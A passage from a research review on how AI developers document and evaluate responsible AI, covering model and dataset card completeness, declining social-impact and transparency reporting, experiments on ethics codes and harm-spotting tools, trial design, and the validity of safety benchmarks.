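Surveys and interviews depend on what people say about their own work, whereas anyone can open a published model card and see whether the limitations section is blank. Developers fill in the technical parts of these documents far more often than the parts about harm, and since 2022 they have reported less about some harms. But the documents are better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do.

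### Model cards and dataset cards

Most of the large counts come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its model card template has sections on training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. A datasheet is a similar document for a dataset. It records why someone collected the data, where the data came from and who labelled them. Hugging Face's version, the dataset card, also has sections on personal information, biases and the dataset's effect on society.

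*What's documented in AI?* covered the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads. (The paper gives the share with cards as 44.2%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The table shows how many cards had something in each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
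| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the 2% figure for environmental impact overstates how many developers wrote about it. Of the 639 cards with such a section, 542 contained standard text inserted by model-building software, so their developers may never have thought about the subject. The evaluation sections usually gave overall scores rather than the separate results by age or sex that the original template asked for.

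For the experiment on downloads, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average, so lack of time is not a convincing excuse for leaving one blank. Forty minutes is enough to describe existing test results but not to run new tests. A blank evaluation section may therefore mean that the developer had no results to report.

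Software did the counting by searching for keywords, so it could miss limitations discussed in unusual wording and give full credit to a single useless sentence. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* rated a smaller sample question by question and found that the information was often vague. It also found that popular models on Hugging Face were no better documented than less popular ones, which conflicts with the table. Model cards from companies and on GitHub tended to be more complete, so the Hugging Face averages may understate how much large companies document.

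Dataset cards follow a similar pattern. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. More than half had a card, but nearly half of those cards were empty, leaving 7,433 with any content. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86% had all five main sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. In the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

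Yang and colleagues were fairly positive about the finer detail, because 14 of the 17 suggested subsections had completion rates above 50%. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found more gaps. It hand-coded 321 dataset cards and found ten of 19 subsections empty in at least 57% of them. Only 18% recorded who had produced the source data. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the method, since Yang and colleagues again used keywords and seem to have calculated completion rates within sections that people had included.

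These counts are three or four years old, and newer ones are harder to interpret. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 varied model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 60% covered uses the model was not suitable for, and about 20% covered interpretability. The evaluation figure is much higher than in 2022, but it may not show an improvement because the sample and criteria were different.

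*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined a different type of document, the AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and where they came from. In inventories generated for Hugging Face models, the largest gaps were in the fields that correspond to a model card. Limitations, safety information and responsible use were among the least complete, and only 19 inventories had an entry for energy consumption. Some fields could also be missing because the software failed to find information written in ordinary prose. Neither of the newer studies repeats the 2022 method, so they can't show whether cards have become more complete, but the neglected topics are much the same.

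### What developers report about social impact

Most models on Hugging Face do not have millions of users. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on prominent foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. (Reuel also led the survey of 1,000 organisations discussed earlier.) The team collected 186 first-party reports, which developers published when they released a model, including technical reports, model cards and blog posts. They also collected 248 sources from after release. Of these, 211 came from outsiders, 17 came from the developers themselves, and 20 covered both a developer's own models and its competitors'.

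Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions of social impact. For bias, for example, a report that didn't mention it scored 0, and one with a vague statement such as "we check for bias" scored 1. A report that gave a result on a named test scored 2 if it explained little of the method, and 3 if it explained enough for an outsider to understand the result properly. The rules were more lenient for environmental and financial costs, where a report could score 1 just by naming the hardware or running time from which someone else could estimate the cost.

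| Dimension | What it covers | Release reports scoring 0 | Average score at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violence, culturally offensive material | 50% | 0.91 |
| Unequal performance | Worse results for some groups or languages | 65% | 0.72 |
| Bias | Stereotypes and harmful associations | 67% | 0.70 |
| Environmental cost | Energy use and carbon emissions | 59% | 0.66 |
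| Financial cost | Cost of computing and infrastructure | 54% | 0.54 |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal or protected information | 83% | 0.28 |
| Labour | Conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% | 0.12 |

The averages in the last column combine the study's quarterly figures. The scores measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the test was, so a thorough account of a badly designed bias test could score 3. The scoring seems reliable, since two annotators working independently gave an item the same score in 85% of 390 cases.

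Reuel and colleagues emphasise that first-party reports, including some results that developers published later, averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Much of that gap comes from how the averages handle omissions. A developer's release report gets a zero for every dimension it leaves out, but an outside study of bias is in the data only because it reports on bias. Where developers reported anything at release, they averaged about 1.7, which cuts the gap by about half, though outsiders still gave more detail.

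Outsiders can't fill every gap either. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer knows what it paid its data labellers. The researchers found no third-party evaluations of labour.

Reporting on environmental impact and bias has declined. Weighted by the number of models, the average environmental score fell from 1.7 in 2022 to about 0.6 in 2023 and 2024, and then to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The average for bias fell from 0.9 in 2022 and 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 2025. One reason could be that the later years include many new developers, who may never have reported much. But reporting has also declined within companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reuel and colleagues describe similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

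The decline is uneven, though. Reuel and colleagues date the fall in environmental reporting to after the third quarter of 2023, but the average had already roughly halved at the start of that year. In the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, the average for all seven dimensions rose to its highest level since early 2024. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so the rise could easily be chance.

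### The reasons developers give

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in autumn 2025. Five worked at companies, two at nonprofits, two in universities and one at a civil society organisation. One company employee said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The employee also said their company considered bias to a reasonable extent but downplayed it because of the political climate.

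This would explain why sensitive content has the highest score. A chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker immediately, while one that gives slightly worse answers in Swahili is less likely to make the news. Interviewees said companies already treat toxic output as a risk to their reputation.

Another company employee said the environment had become a touchy subject, and that companies "just don't report anything" to avoid looking bad. A developer that rents computers also may not know which data centre its model ran in, and it can't work out the emissions without knowing how the local electricity was generated. But many developers did report their environmental impact in 2022, so these practical obstacles can't explain most of the later decline. Labour reporting, by contrast, was always rare, and interviewees described it as overlooked and hard to measure.

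The interviews suggest possible motives but are weak evidence of how common each one is. Under the interview guide, interviewers showed participants charts of the trends before asking what caused them, which invites people to offer an explanation even if they don't know one. Some participants were also talking about other companies. The person who said that sensitive content gets very intensive evaluation "especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic" may have been relying on reputation.

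### Did transparency really fall from 58 to 40?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much energy it used to train its main model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI summarised the fall as AI companies becoming less transparent. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but they also changed almost everything about how they measured transparency.

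| Edition | Average | Companies | Source of the evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | All 14 companies submitted reports | The same 100 |
| 2025 | 40.7 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers prepared six | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because companies were asked for information, so the rise overstates how much they had improved their public documents unprompted. In their submissions, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of these disclosures were simple clarifications, such as that a company didn't use human labour to create training data.

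Scores fell in 2025 partly because the index's criteria became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation". Wan and colleagues decided that this was useless, and now require a list of the capabilities that the company specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose the point. Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, a company can now get credit for admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

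The companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined, and Midjourney and xAI had the lowest scores, at 14 each. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and the paper gives enough information to work out both scores for eight of them. The average for those eight fell from about 53 to 47, a drop of about six points rather than 17. Stricter indicators could account for some or all of that drop.

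The average also combines scores that moved in opposite directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while the other six of the eight companies fell from an average of about 50 to about 35. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Mistral's fall is at least partly due to how the index gathered evidence, since Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports that the researchers prepared scored about half as much as those that companies wrote themselves. Meta submitted a report in both years, so this can't explain its decline.

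The best evidence of a real decline is what individual companies stopped disclosing, because it doesn't depend on how an average is calculated. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of words), the energy used and the carbon emitted, then withheld all three a year later. Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4. These examples show that several companies disclosed less, but not that the whole industry became a third less transparent.

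### Which benchmarks developers report

Stanford HAI checked which well-known benchmarks developers reported for their leading models. It looked at nine benchmarks for capability, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and nine for safety and responsible AI. The second group includes BBQ for social bias, SimpleQA for factual accuracy, and StrongREJECT for resistance to prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

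| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral 3 Large (Mistral) | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2's single responsible AI result was for StrongREJECT, which no other developer in the table reported. In total, developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and five of 63 possible responsible AI results. Newer models have since replaced those in the table, so it describes practice around the end of 2025.

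Buyers can compare most of these models on programming but not on bias. This is a problem whatever the companies do internally, and it would remain even if every one of these benchmarks were a perfect measure. The four developers with zeros may still have run safety tests. Stanford HAI notes that leading developers conduct internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. A company might also have good reasons to prefer its own test to a public one from 2021.

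Someone who read only one of the three studies could get a very misleading idea of which companies take responsible AI seriously. OpenAI reported only one of the nine benchmarks, but it is one of just four companies that Wan and colleagues credit with testing for risks before release and publishing the results at release. Google reported none of the nine and isn't among those four, but it has the highest average of any developer, 1.30, in the social impact study by Reuel and colleagues. Meta comes second there with 1.18, largely because of its detailed environmental reporting, even though its transparency score halved. The social impact study averages many releases over several years, while the other two look at one recent model per company.

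### What does silence mean?

A missing result could mean that nobody ran the test, or that the company ran it and kept the result private, perhaps because the result was bad or because its lawyers worried about how someone might use it in court. Readers often can't tell which from the published record.

Published model documents don't show how many developers tested for bias without publishing the results. In an invented example, 100 developers release models and 20 publish a bias test. The documents would be the same whether 40 developers had run a test or 80. If 40 had, then 20 of the 80 developers who published no test had still run one, and most developers would need persuading to test. If 80 had, then 60 of those 80 had run one, and most developers would need persuading to publish.

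There is good evidence that companies sometimes have information they don't publish. Those that provided new facts for the 2024 transparency index already had them or could have obtained them earlier. A study of companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration found that 11 of 16 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protected their models from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, but it would have been wrong to infer from the earlier count that most companies had no protection.

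Results also appear late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it, and environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out well after the models did. It isn't clear whether the companies had these results at release or produced them afterwards. Either way, people who chose one of these models in its first months did so without them.

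Legal caution is most plausible as a reason for withholding information about training data. Several developers face copyright lawsuits, and a list of sources could help the plaintiffs. Google gave Wan and colleagues other reasons for withholding information, including trade secrets, the risk of attackers tampering with data sources, and the lack of a standard method for measuring environmental impact. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same general answer that the information was proprietary. Some of these reasons may be sincere, but they don't apply equally to all information. For example, publishing bias test results wouldn't help a competitor copy a model.

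IBM is a counterexample, since it received credit for all 34 indicators on how it built its model, including data, energy and cost. So disclosure is possible for at least some companies. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want assurances about what they are buying. It also put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, so it may have fewer secrets worth protecting than a company that spends far more.

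In other cases, the simplest explanation is that no test existed. Interviewees told Reuel and colleagues that most kinds of social impact lack good evaluations, and that designing new ones takes a very long time. A nonprofit employee mentioned a shortage of researchers to do the work. The lack of tests fits privacy and labour, where scores have been low throughout the data, better than it fits environmental impact, where developers used to report more.

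Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by stating what they haven't tested for. Reuel and colleagues had a scoring rule for reports that disclosed the absence of an evaluation, but they found no such reports.

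## Has any framework been shown to change what gets built?

Hardly anyone has run a test that could answer this question. In the existing experiments, researchers measured how people answered hypothetical questions, how many harms they could list, or how well they did on a programming exercise. The researchers did not follow any product to its release to check whether a framework had changed it.

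### What evaluators have tested so far

Between October and December 2022, Berman and colleagues searched earlier reviews and a large library of computing research for responsible AI tools. They found 243 and excluded 98, leaving 145. The exclusions were 35 formulas and algorithms that practitioners can't use directly, 17 sets of high-level principles, 15 purely conceptual proposals, 14 information services, and some tools that were obsolete or off the topic.

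Berman and colleagues then studied 27 of the 145 tools closely, through 37 publications. Companies had made 15 of the 27, and ten were software toolkits. The sample was chosen to cover different types of tool, kinds of creator and stages of development. Unusual types of tool therefore get as much weight as common ones, so the results can't give a percentage for the whole field. The researchers also preferred tools with signs of adoption, although they found no evidence of use for seven. Tools that people use are probably more likely to be evaluated, so the sample may overstate how often tools are evaluated. But the researchers searched only for public documents in English, so they would have missed any trial that a company kept private.

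Most of the evaluations were about usability. Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly, and two of those described early results from a class and a series of pilot workshops. The most common methods were workshops, surveys and worked examples, which demonstrate the tool on a sample problem. In three publications, the developers reported only their own experience of using the tool. Berman and colleagues' list of methods includes no randomised trials.

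Even the evaluations that aimed for realism left out much of what determines whether a tool changes anything. Participants usually tried the tools alone, often on familiar public datasets such as one from the 1994 US census. In one evaluation, participants acted as their team's decision-maker and reviewed a colleague's analysis. They therefore didn't have to find someone with the authority to act on a result, which is where many practitioners get stuck.

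Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed a larger set. They included every tool they found that met their criteria, 226 in all, so their results do give a rate. For 82 of the tools (36.3%), the documentation mentioned some check of usability or effectiveness. (The paper says that 151 had none, but 226 minus 82 is 144.)

The 36.3% figure uses a loose definition of a check, which includes hypothetical case studies and tests that the code worked. Model cards qualified because the original paper included two example cards, but these can't show that anyone built a different model. Kuehnert and colleagues don't report how many tools had proved effective when tested in a real workplace. They did leave out later tests by other people, but they doubt that a busy organisation would look for those.

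Experiments are rare in research on practitioners too. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed. Their criteria excluded research on general software engineering, so the total number of relevant experiments is somewhat higher.

### Codes, reminders and technical advice

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it works that way in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. A random half read a short version of the code and got a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical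 standards.

Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. In one scenario, a developer could either download company data onto a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. About 84% of professionals chose to stay late, both among those who had seen the code (41 of 49) and among those who hadn't (47 of 56). The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the researchers' university, that they were "unable to find any effect of the code of ethics on developer decision making".

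This is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of those who didn't. With groups this small, the true difference could be anything from a 6-point decrease to a 31-point increase. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal. In other fields, several earlier studies found that having a code reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

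McNamara and colleagues also examined whether awareness of real scandals affects developers' decisions. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during inspections. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal were willing to write software that evades a test, but 12 of the other 44 were. The researchers didn't control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the result raises the possibility that a story about real consequences influences developers more than a list of rules.

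A later field experiment came closest to measuring what gets built, because the participants had to build something. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers write algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability from the sort of information in a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university training course, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

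- The first received training data that didn't represent the population properly, a common problem in practice.
- The second received representative data.
- The third received the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder, and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for this kind of flaw.

The researchers then ran each algorithm on 20,000 people whose real test scores they knew. They also changed some applicants' recorded gender, and nothing else, to see whether the prediction changed.

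Most of the bias came from the flawed data. The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing random error. Suppose an algorithm underrates women by five points on average, with individual errors scattered widely around that average. The reminder would mostly reduce the scatter, and the algorithm would still underrate women by close to five points.

Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and they ended up with worse algorithms than engineers who got only the reminder. The success of those who understood it is weaker evidence that the advice helped, since they may have been better engineers to begin with.

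Cowgill and colleagues presented these results in a four-page summary without effect sizes, so we can't tell how much the reminder helped. A graded assignment also differs from commercial work, which has customers and product managers pushing to launch. Still, the experiment suggests that a company with a limited budget should fix its data before writing a longer guide.

### Tools for spotting harms

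More recent experiments test whether a tool helps people think of ways an AI system could hurt someone. *Farsight* (2024) reports a test of the harm-spotting software mentioned earlier, with 42 people at Google who build AI prototypes. They first spent ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser. They then examined a different system using Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide, with 14 people randomly assigned to each. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser without any help.

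People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the final exercise than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. Both increases are very large, about 1.2 times the typical variation between people. People who had used the written guide listed an average of 0.14 fewer harms. The guide combined Microsoft's existing exercise for anticipating harms with a published taxonomy of 20 harm categories.

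The guide's failure is interesting because the guide resembles the frameworks most organisations would find, but 14 people are too few to show that it never helps. It is also unclear whether longer lists are better. Three raters from a panel of seven scored each harm's likelihood and severity, and the average scores didn't improve, but the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The final exercise was also in the same session, so the improvement might have faded by the following week.

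Nahar, Yang and colleagues (*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, 2025) tested stories more directly, on people who were mostly not enthusiasts for responsible AI. They advertised a study of machine learning evaluation in general and screened 291 responses, which should have made the sample less skewed towards enthusiasts. For their own projects, the 29 participants filled in parts of Microsoft's impact assessment, a form on which a team describes who its system could affect, how it could harm them and what the team will do about it.

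Everyone completed the first part without stories. For the second part, a randomly chosen group read two ordinary stories about AI harm, and the rest read two designed to be surprising, severe and concrete. In one of the designed stories, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until the one disabled employee who needs it is trapped inside for hours.

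| | Ordinary stories | Surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first part, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on the second part, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed in the second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who saw the surprising stories spent roughly three times as long on the form. These results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that they spent ten times more. Both types of story were about the same length, so extra reading can't explain the difference. Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 participants and nine replied. The six who had seen surprising stories described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection. This is the study's only evidence of an effect on real systems, and it comes from six people describing their own work.

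Nahar and colleagues didn't test whether the impact assessment works, because both groups used it. At one technology organisation, they observed that staff largely ignored the assessment templates and that one team filled them in afterwards purely to show clients it had complied.

A researcher was present in both of these experiments, which probably made people try harder. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined researchers' checklist responses for EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, and found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. When authors answered "no" to an item, 44.9% of their justifications were brief or empty. Some of the papers may have had no notable risks, and there was no comparison group to show whether authors would have thought about risk even less without the checklist.

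### A trial that could answer the question

To test whether impact assessments make products safer, several large companies could randomly assign half of their product teams to complete one before settling on a design. The other teams would spend the same number of hours discussing risks without the form, because otherwise a good result might only show that it helps to spend time thinking about risks.

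The companies should choose the main outcome before the trial starts, so that they can't measure 20 things and then pick whichever looks best. A good choice is the share of teams that launch a product with a serious fault, as judged by independent testers who don't know which teams used the form. This is better than counting the safety changes each team records, because the form prompts teams to record more of them. The companies would have to define a serious fault in advance, perhaps as an error rate at least twice as high for one age group as for another. They should also track delays and cancellations, because a form that stopped every launch would reduce the share of faulty launches to zero.

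The analysis should keep every team in its original group, including teams that ignored the form. Most engineers who received technical advice from Cowgill and colleagues didn't follow it. If the companies counted only the teams that filled in the form carefully, they would be comparing their most conscientious teams with everybody else.

Another problem is spillover, which happens when staff take what they learn from an assessment to teams that don't use one. If assessments cut the rate of faulty launches by 15 percentage points, but a third of the comparison teams pick up the same habits, the measured difference in the trial will be only about 10 points. Assigning whole departments, instead of individual teams, to use assessments or go without would reduce spillover.

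The trial also has to be large enough. Suppose that 30% of teams would normally launch a product with a serious fault. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of teams needed in each group is then roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the share of faulty launches without the assessment and *p*₂ is the share with it. If the assessment reduces the share from 30% to 20%, this gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 teams in each group.

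| Faulty launches without the assessment | Faulty launches with it | Teams in each group | Teams in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 60 | 120 |
| 30% | 15% | 120 | 240 |
| 30% | 20% | 290 | 580 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,250 | 2,500 |

Assigning whole departments would raise these numbers, since teams in the same department tend to be similar. With five teams per department and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the total would rise by 40%, from 580 to about 810.

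The lender from earlier sections has 40 models, so it could put only 20 in each group. If its tool cut faulty launches from 30% to 20%, we would expect six faulty launches in the group without the tool and four in the group with it, a difference that could easily be luck. The lender would have about an 11% chance of getting a statistically significant result. To be significant, the difference would have to be around 27 points, nearly three times the true effect. A small pilot will therefore usually miss a modest benefit, and when it does detect one, it will greatly overestimate its size.

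Experiments on spotting harms that have 14 people per tool can also detect only very large effects. Given how much people varied in Nahar and colleagues' study, researchers need about 16 people in each group to detect a difference of one harm per person, and about 240 in each group to detect a difference of a quarter of a harm.

### Is it reasonable to demand trials?

Few companies have 580 product teams, and most would be reluctant to let outsiders count their faulty launches. Testing also faces objections in principle, and Berman and colleagues discuss several of them even though they want more testing of effectiveness.

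One problem with trials is that they require the tool to stay the same. Many responsible AI tools are software that developers constantly update, and the way people build AI keeps changing too. A two-year trial might produce precise results for a version that nobody uses any more.

Workplaces also differ, so an assessment might succeed at a company whose managers already care about ethics and fail at a startup with nobody to read it. Researchers who tested it at the first company might credit the assessment for changes that were due to the managers.

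There is also no agreement on what counts as success. Berman and colleagues point out that the field has no clearly defined measures for changes in how people develop AI or in the systems they produce. An engineer and a rejected loan applicant might reasonably disagree about whether a system had become fairer. Critics of school testing have long complained that a narrow measure can capture skill at taking tests instead of learning. Similarly, teams in a trial of fairness tools could learn to improve the one error rate that the testers check.

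The last objection is that proving effectiveness costs money. Many of these tools come from small groups with little funding, and demanding proof might discourage them from trying anything new.

Berman and colleagues reply that researchers in education and medicine face similar difficulties and still run trials. Schools change policies, pupils switch classes mid-study, and teachers go on strike. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US collection of evidence on teaching programmes, has standards for judging these trials that cover problems such as too many participants dropping out or pupils moving between groups.

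When researchers in these fields can't assign people at random, they can use other methods, such as comparing early and late adopters of a policy. The lender could compare its departments in the same way. The World Bank has set up programmes that help pay for rigorous evaluations of development projects. Berman and colleagues mention no similar programme for responsible AI tools in their review.

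The comparison has limits, as Berman and colleagues acknowledge. AI development has had little public oversight, and its practitioners rarely need formal accreditation, so no one can demand evidence the way a medical regulator can. Researchers in education and medicine have also had trouble reproducing results, and they still argue about how much weight randomised trials deserve.

The objections are good reasons not to demand a trial of every tool, but much weaker reasons never to run one. A trial can test a stable idea, such as making teams list the people they might harm before they settle on a design, even if the form's layout changes halfway through. Differences between workplaces are a reason to run the trial at several companies. Disagreement about outcomes is a problem for every kind of evaluation, including a manager's impression that the new process is helping.

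Cost is the most serious objection to trials of this size, especially since new frameworks appear faster than anyone could test them this way. Berman and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by breaking down how a tool is meant to work into steps and testing each separately. An impact assessment, for example, works only if the team completes it honestly and notices a harm it would otherwise have missed, someone with authority acts on the finding, and the resulting change helps the people affected. The experiments on Farsight and on surprising stories tested whether people notice more harms, and required a few dozen gift cards and some researchers' time. If a tool fails at that stage, a trial with 580 teams is unnecessary. Large trials could then be kept for the few frameworks that pass the early tests and that many organisations use or governments plan to require.

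## Do responsible AI benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Running a benchmark takes hours, while a trial with 580 product teams would take years. A benchmark also tests the AI system instead of the process that produced it. Benchmarks could therefore supply much of the evidence that other frameworks lack, but only if their scores measure what people think they measure, and often they don't. For example, scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ, the two open safety datasets that developers reported most in 2024, depend partly on a model's general capability.

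### How many there are, and how few developers use

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 public text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. It defines safety broadly, to include bias, toxic output and resistance to manipulation.

| Year | New safety datasets |
|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2022 | 17 |
| 2023 | 43 |
| 2024 | 59 |

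The 2024 figure may be slightly inflated because the team put its catalogue online that January and asked for suggestions, so anyone with a new dataset to promote could submit it. Also, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones.

Other counts use different units, so they don't measure how much the field has grown since 2024. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. The Responsible AI Measures Dataset (Rismani and colleagues, 2025) lists 791 measures from 257 computing papers, but a measure can be as small as a single fairness formula.

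Developers use very few of these datasets. Röttger and colleagues checked the 29 releases behind the 50 top-ranked models on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Thirteen reported no safety results. The other 16 used a total of 14 open datasets, six of which appeared in only one release. TruthfulQA appeared in eight releases and BBQ in six, and no other dataset appeared in more than three. Eleven of the 16 also used private data that outsiders can't examine.

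*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier version of the same review, which found 102 datasets, 12 of them in use by March 2024. The later version lists 42 more datasets, but only two more in use. The comparison is a little unfair, since datasets from late 2024 came out after all 29 releases.

### What construct validity means

Construct validity is the degree to which a test's score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot check a personality test by observing personality directly.

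CrowS-Pairs is a bias benchmark made of paired sentences. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical but mention different groups, such as "Old people can't manage their money" and "Young people can't manage their money" (an invented example). A language model can assign a probability to any sentence, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the higher probability to the sentence that states the stereotype. People take a score of 50% to mean that the model is unbiased.

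Suppose the lender from earlier sections chooses a model for its customer chatbot because it scored 50% on 1,000 such pairs. The model may have reached that score through two strong biases that cancelled out, by preferring the stereotype in all 250 pairs about age and the opposite in all 250 pairs about gender, while splitting the remaining 500 evenly.

Even a model that shows no preference in any pair could treat customers unequally, because the benchmark measures which text about groups the model rates as more likely, not how it responds to members of those groups. The lender could test for unequal treatment by sending the chatbot 200 loan enquiries that differ only in the customer's stated age, which is 30 in half of them and 68 in the other half. If the chatbot advises 40 of the older customers to consult a relative first, but only five of the younger ones, it treats the two groups differently,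 whatever its benchmark score. Conversely, a model could have learned many stereotypes from its training data and still give everyone the same advice.

Researchers split construct validity into several narrower questions. Content validity is how fully a test covers what it is meant to measure. CrowS-Pairs, for example, covers nine kinds of bias but mainly American stereotypes. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts later outcomes, such as the advice customers receive. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of something else.

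### Audits of how researchers build benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit. The researchers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and narrowed these to 2,189 by keyword, then to 522 with the help of a language model. From these, 29 experts selected and assessed 445 that introduced a benchmark.

About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 81 is better than one that scores 79 or whether the difference is due to chance. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

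The audit covers benchmarks in general, and only about 8% of the articles were about alignment, the category closest to safety. When two experts assessed the same article, their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall finding that weaknesses are common.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria, including whether domain experts had helped with the design and whether users had somewhere to report problems. Each criterion was worth up to 15 points, and an average of 10 counted as reasonably good. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, came last with an average of 5.5. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy way to reproduce the original results, and 14 neither tested the same model repeatedly nor reported how uncertain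 their results were.

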